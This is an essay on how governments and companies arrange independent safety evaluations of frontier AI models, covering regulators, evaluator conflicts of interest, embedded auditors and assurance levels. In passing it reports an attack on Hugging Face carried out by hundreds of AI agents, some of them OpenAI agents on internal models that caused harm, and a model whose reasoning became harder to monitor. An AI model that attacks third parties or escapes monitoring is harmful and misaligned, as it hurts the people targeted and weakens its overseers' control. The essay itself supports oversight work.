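The federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI concentrates on national security risks and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She accepts that its tests may be rigorous but argues that they are not independent of the industry. The New York Times had reported that the White House was considering reviewing new models before release, possibly with intelligence agencies overseeing the process, but an unfavourable review would not necessarily have stopped a release.

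Agreements like these may put more pressure on developers than the word "voluntary" suggests, because the same government can restrict their exports. The export control directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5, which is more than the EU has done to any model. But a directive like that produces no test results. To find out what a model can do, a government still needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal right to test the model.

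Some US states require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and disclose, with each new frontier model, how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The public can see some documents under SB 53 that it can't see through the EU's confidential requests, but the law doesn't give California the right to test a model itself.

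The two systems also treated the Hugging Face attack differently. SB 53 defines reportable incidents so narrowly that California did not require a report, as Goyal and colleagues explained. In Europe, OpenAI had to report the attack to the AI Office, and according to Virkkunen it did. The European rule was more useful here, since an official would want to know about an attack by hundreds of AI agents even if nobody was injured.

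### Is legal access enough?

The main reason to think the EU's powers will suffice is how strong they are. Lawfare ranks them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission can get more access than any outside evaluator has had, choose its own questions and fine a developer that refuses. A developer that knows officials may later run their own tests also has good reason to answer their letters carefully.

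The Commission has some people who can use this access. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, most with technical backgrounds, and that over 40 worked in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can directly appoint any of the 60 independent experts on its scientific panel to an evaluation if they meet its rules on independence (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

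That is still a small staff for the job. Apollo's visit to OpenAI will take six people four months, or 24 person-months, to study one kind of risk at one company. Forty people work 480 person-months a year, enough for 20 such studies if they did nothing else, but they also have to read developers' replies, follow up incidents and prepare cases that will hold up in court. The developer may also have replaced the model by the end of a four-month study. The AI Office can probably manage a few deep evaluations a year, so it will have to rely on what developers tell it about most of the rest.

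More staff would not settle what counts as a good result. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access is necessary but that the AI Office still relies on developers' own definitions and criteria. Her example is OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success.

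Suppose a model solves 30 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% under OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes, 30% if refusals count as failures, and 50% if the evaluator ignores them. OpenAI chose the cautious rule and disclosed it. But another developer could choose a different rule, and a regulator comparing the two scores might conclude that the more cautious company had the more dangerous model.

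Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office control a public list of the points in a model's development where developers make such choices. Developers would have to say what they chose at each point and why. This would make companies much easier to compare, and a regulator with few staff could compare them mostly by reading. The regulator would still have to decide which choices to accept. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway. At present, the developer decides how much loss of monitoring is too much.

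In an open letter to EU leaders, several advocacy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also think the EU needs to be able to verify what developers declare about themselves, such as their computing power use and their models' test results, according to Uuk, whose newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, itself an advocacy group. Using these powers may be politically difficult because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

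The critics are right that staff and standards are now a bigger obstacle than the law, but verifying each declaration need not take close to 24 months of work. The AI Office could pick 20 of a developer's published test results at random and rerun them on the same version of the model. If the developer had misreported one result in ten, and a rerun always exposed the error, the chance of catching at least one would be about 88% (1 − 0.9^20). These spot checks would not catch a badly designed test whose results were reported honestly. For that, the Commission would need evaluators who can write better tests.

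## Who checks the AI evaluators?

A regulator who relies on an outside evaluator has to judge whether the evaluator is competent, has enough access to the model, is willing to report bad news and is free to publish it. If the evaluator falls short on any of these, an unsafe model can get the same reassuring report as a safe one.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the chance that an evaluator publicly reports a serious problem when there is one. Roughly,

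r = a × c × w × f,

where *a* is the chance that her access covers the problem, *c* the chance that she then notices it, *w* the chance that she is willing to report it, and *f* the chance that her contract lets her. Suppose one model in five has a serious problem and evaluators never raise false alarms. After a clean report, the chance of a problem is

0.2(1 − r) / (0.2(1 − r) + 0.8).

If *a* is 0.7, *c* is 0.8 and the other two are 0.9, then *r* is about 45%, and a clean report lowers the chance of a problem only from 20% to 12%. If all four are 0.95, a clean report lowers that chance to about 4%. A regulator can't measure these values, but she can ask about the arrangements that affect them.

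### What evaluators depend on

AI companies usually decide which evaluators can test their models and for how long. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test, five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but gave it four. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, says in its voluntary standard AEF-1 that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. These figures come from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), in which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says the companies "have all the bargaining power".

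Evaluators who want future access to an AI laboratory have a reason to be polite to it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

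Even METR, which takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies because they give it free computing power and access to unreleased models. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

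In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computing, data, money and model access the test needs. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled only the design were at most partly independent. They count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, METR was only partly independent in the Hugging Face investigation, even though it accepted no fee.

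Other evaluators have more ordinary conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper also warns about evaluators who own shares in an AI company or later take a job there.

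### The comparison with credit ratings

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them and could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

Ratings shopping distorts ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each estimate a bond's risk on a 100-point scale, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the seller publishes only the lowest estimate, the published figure will be about 8.5 points too low on average. An agency that wants more business also has a reason to err in the seller's favour.

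The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Fees were only part of the reason. The rating agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

AI companies that choose their own evaluators can shop for a lenient one, much as bond sellers shopped for ratings. But a bond seller needed a rating, because many investors could buy only highly rated bonds. An AI company has often been able to release a model without any outside report, so it can respond to a strict evaluator by inviting none at all. METR and some other evaluators take no fees and depend on AI companies mainly for access, which a reform of payment alone would not change. Mistakes are also harder to discover in AI, because bonds default publicly, while a model's dangerous ability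 may go unnoticed for years.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this kind of conflict comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions for the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

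The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. If the 7% were all real violations, then 52 of every 93 factories that passed (56%) were breaking the limit. A factory that passed was therefore almost as likely to be breaking the limit as one chosen at random, so a pass gave the regulator almost no information.

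Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Applied roughly to the particulate figures, that reduction would leave about 10 of the 51 false passes. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they polluted.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at the same time, so it can't show how much each change contributed. An AI model is also harder to recheck than a chimney. A technician with the right instrument can measure the smoke again, but a second AI evaluator needs the same version of the model, the same tools and an agreed way of scoring. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did, but their incentives are similar enough that a regulator should want random checks without waiting for such evidence.

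### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Six METR researchers have since received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

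Anthropic has given up the right to block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove information only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR had much worse terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

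No other evaluator has terms as good as METR's. Anthropic has created three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But a bank inspector works for the government and has a legal right to be there. METR has an agreement with the company it is assessing, and the company could decline to renew it.

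### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September that his company would also expand outside evaluators' access. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

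Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied ever doing.

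In a statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and had seriously breached trust beyond what they described in their open letter. The company said it had not fired them for raising concerns and had never fired anyone for that. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. He adds that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers.

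OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could harm evaluations, because employees help evaluators learn what to look for, and an employee who isn't sure what she is allowed to say will probably say less. A company can reduce this risk by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and by letting someone outside management review any punishment for talking to them.

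### What OpenAI agreed to in November

The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their departure as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but OpenAI included METR among the four organisations in the pilot it announced on 16 November. METR will conduct two assessments, one of alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and one of monitoring. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

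Transluce has published its own terms in unusual detail, which makes it possible to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models, plus selected tests, records and safety documents |
| Further access | Not reported | Transluce can ask, and OpenAI decides |
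| What the company can redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has waived its right to block reports | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce says it does not have employee-level access. It plans to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted report, which is a sensible safeguard, although no regulator is on the committee.

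The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will study at least one such model, and OpenAI agents running on internal models caused harm in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce finds a fault that exists only in an internal model, it will report the fault to the board committee but cannot tell the public.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees not on an approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with something embarrassing to report is unlikely to accept that condition.

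OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Starting small is reasonable, though Altman did not mention a trial period when he made his promise in September.

An evaluator who spends months in a company's offices may come to think like its staff or hope for a job there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest among its protocols. Koivula and Tlaie would also require evaluators to move to a different company after a set time.

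### Four levels of assurance

An official who reads "independently audited" on a company's website can't tell whether the auditor spent an afternoon with the public chatbot or a year with the company's engineers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, so an AAL-2 auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company is unsafe.

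The third column of the table gives the most that a regulator could reasonably infer from a favourable audit at each level.

| Level | How the auditor works | What a regulator could conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system is probably as described, if the company was honest | The best existing practice |
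| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and examines risks across the company | The company's practices are probably sound, unless it hid something important | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust | The same, with less room for a serious omission | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The audit's conclusions hold even if the company tried to mislead the auditor | Not yet feasible |

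METR's access at Anthropic seems to be approaching AAL-2. Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1, because it covers one set of tests and OpenAI chooses most of what Transluce sees. If so, no regulator can yet get a private audit that would withstand a determined attempt to deceive the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. Expiry matters as much as the audit's level of rigor, because a regulator could otherwise cite a rigorous audit of a model that the company replaced two months earlier.

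Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organisations that might do this auditing, so they stand to benefit from more of it. The levels are still useful to a sceptical official because they require an auditor to state what it accepted without checking.

### What California and the EU require

California has passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law requires the Government Operations Agency to certify "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. These organisations can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster.

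The laws create a supply of approved auditors, and recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November would require developers to use them. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. The Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations with advice from the experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

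California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider having officials assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Another proposal would fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. The surcharge would do little harm if audits were compulsory, but it would make any extra, voluntary audit more expensive.

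The experts also want to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This could help people like OpenAI's dismissed researchers if they later wanted to report a danger. Unpaid evaluators such as Transluce's staff might not count as contractors.

None of this is law yet. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

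The EU's rules cover experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier appointments by the Commission. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

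A developer can object to an expert in writing, but it can't veto her. The Commission has to dismiss her over an objection only if the developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that she fails the criteria. Her position is much stronger than Transluce's at OpenAI, which approves each person before the work starts.

The most experienced evaluators, however, would do badly on this test. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all have agreements with OpenAI, and METR has another with Anthropic. The Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so it could still appoint them. If it disqualified everyone with a recent contract, it would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. It would do better to distinguish fees, which an evaluator could lose by being critical, from access agreements that guarantee the evaluator's right to publish.

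### Would the proposed remedies work?

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each AI company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. That would cover the computing credits, but not the staff, for 125 investigations like METR's into the Hugging Face attack. Siegel-Singh has suggested that governments contribute too, and Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding.

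A fund would help evaluators that depend on fees, and it would pay for the computing that METR now gets free. It would not give any evaluator access to models. Under the formula, a developer that rents its computers would pay less than one that buys them and poses the same risk, because renting involves much less capital spending. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis.

Assigning evaluators at random would do more, as long as companies couldn't refuse them. An evaluator would then have nothing to gain from a reputation for leniency. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified people. An expert on biological weapons can't easily investigate whether a model deceives its developers, so officials would have to draw from a separate list for each subject, and some lists might have only two or three names. Evaluators on such a short list would meet the same companies repeatedly,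 so they would need a legal right to return after a critical report.

Accreditation mainly addresses whether auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues want a certification programme for auditors, and a body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model this body on the board that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. An accreditor could test candidates on models with planted faults. If the pass mark were eight faults out of ten, an auditor who finds 90% of faults would pass about 93% of the time, while one who finds half would pass about 5%. The exam would need new faults each year, and a high score would not show that the auditor would report the faults she found in a real company.

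Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which he thinks can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. This is a good reason to let auditors go beyond a fixed checklist. It does little to justify keeping audits voluntary, since SecureBio got just four days under a voluntary arrangement.

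More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking AI companies to give several evaluation groups full editorial control over their reports and the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Suppose each of three groups has a 30% chance of keeping quiet about a serious problem. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three keep quiet is under 3%. If they all fear losing access to the same company, that chance could be close to 30%. The company should also have to publish every report. Otherwise it could quote only the most favorable one, as a bond seller could with credit ratings.

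Evaluators can check each other's work only if they have equal access to the same evidence. The four assessors in OpenAI's pilot are studying different subjects on different terms, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro. If Transluce misses a fault in OpenAI's alignment tests, the other three may never have seen those tests and so could not catch it.
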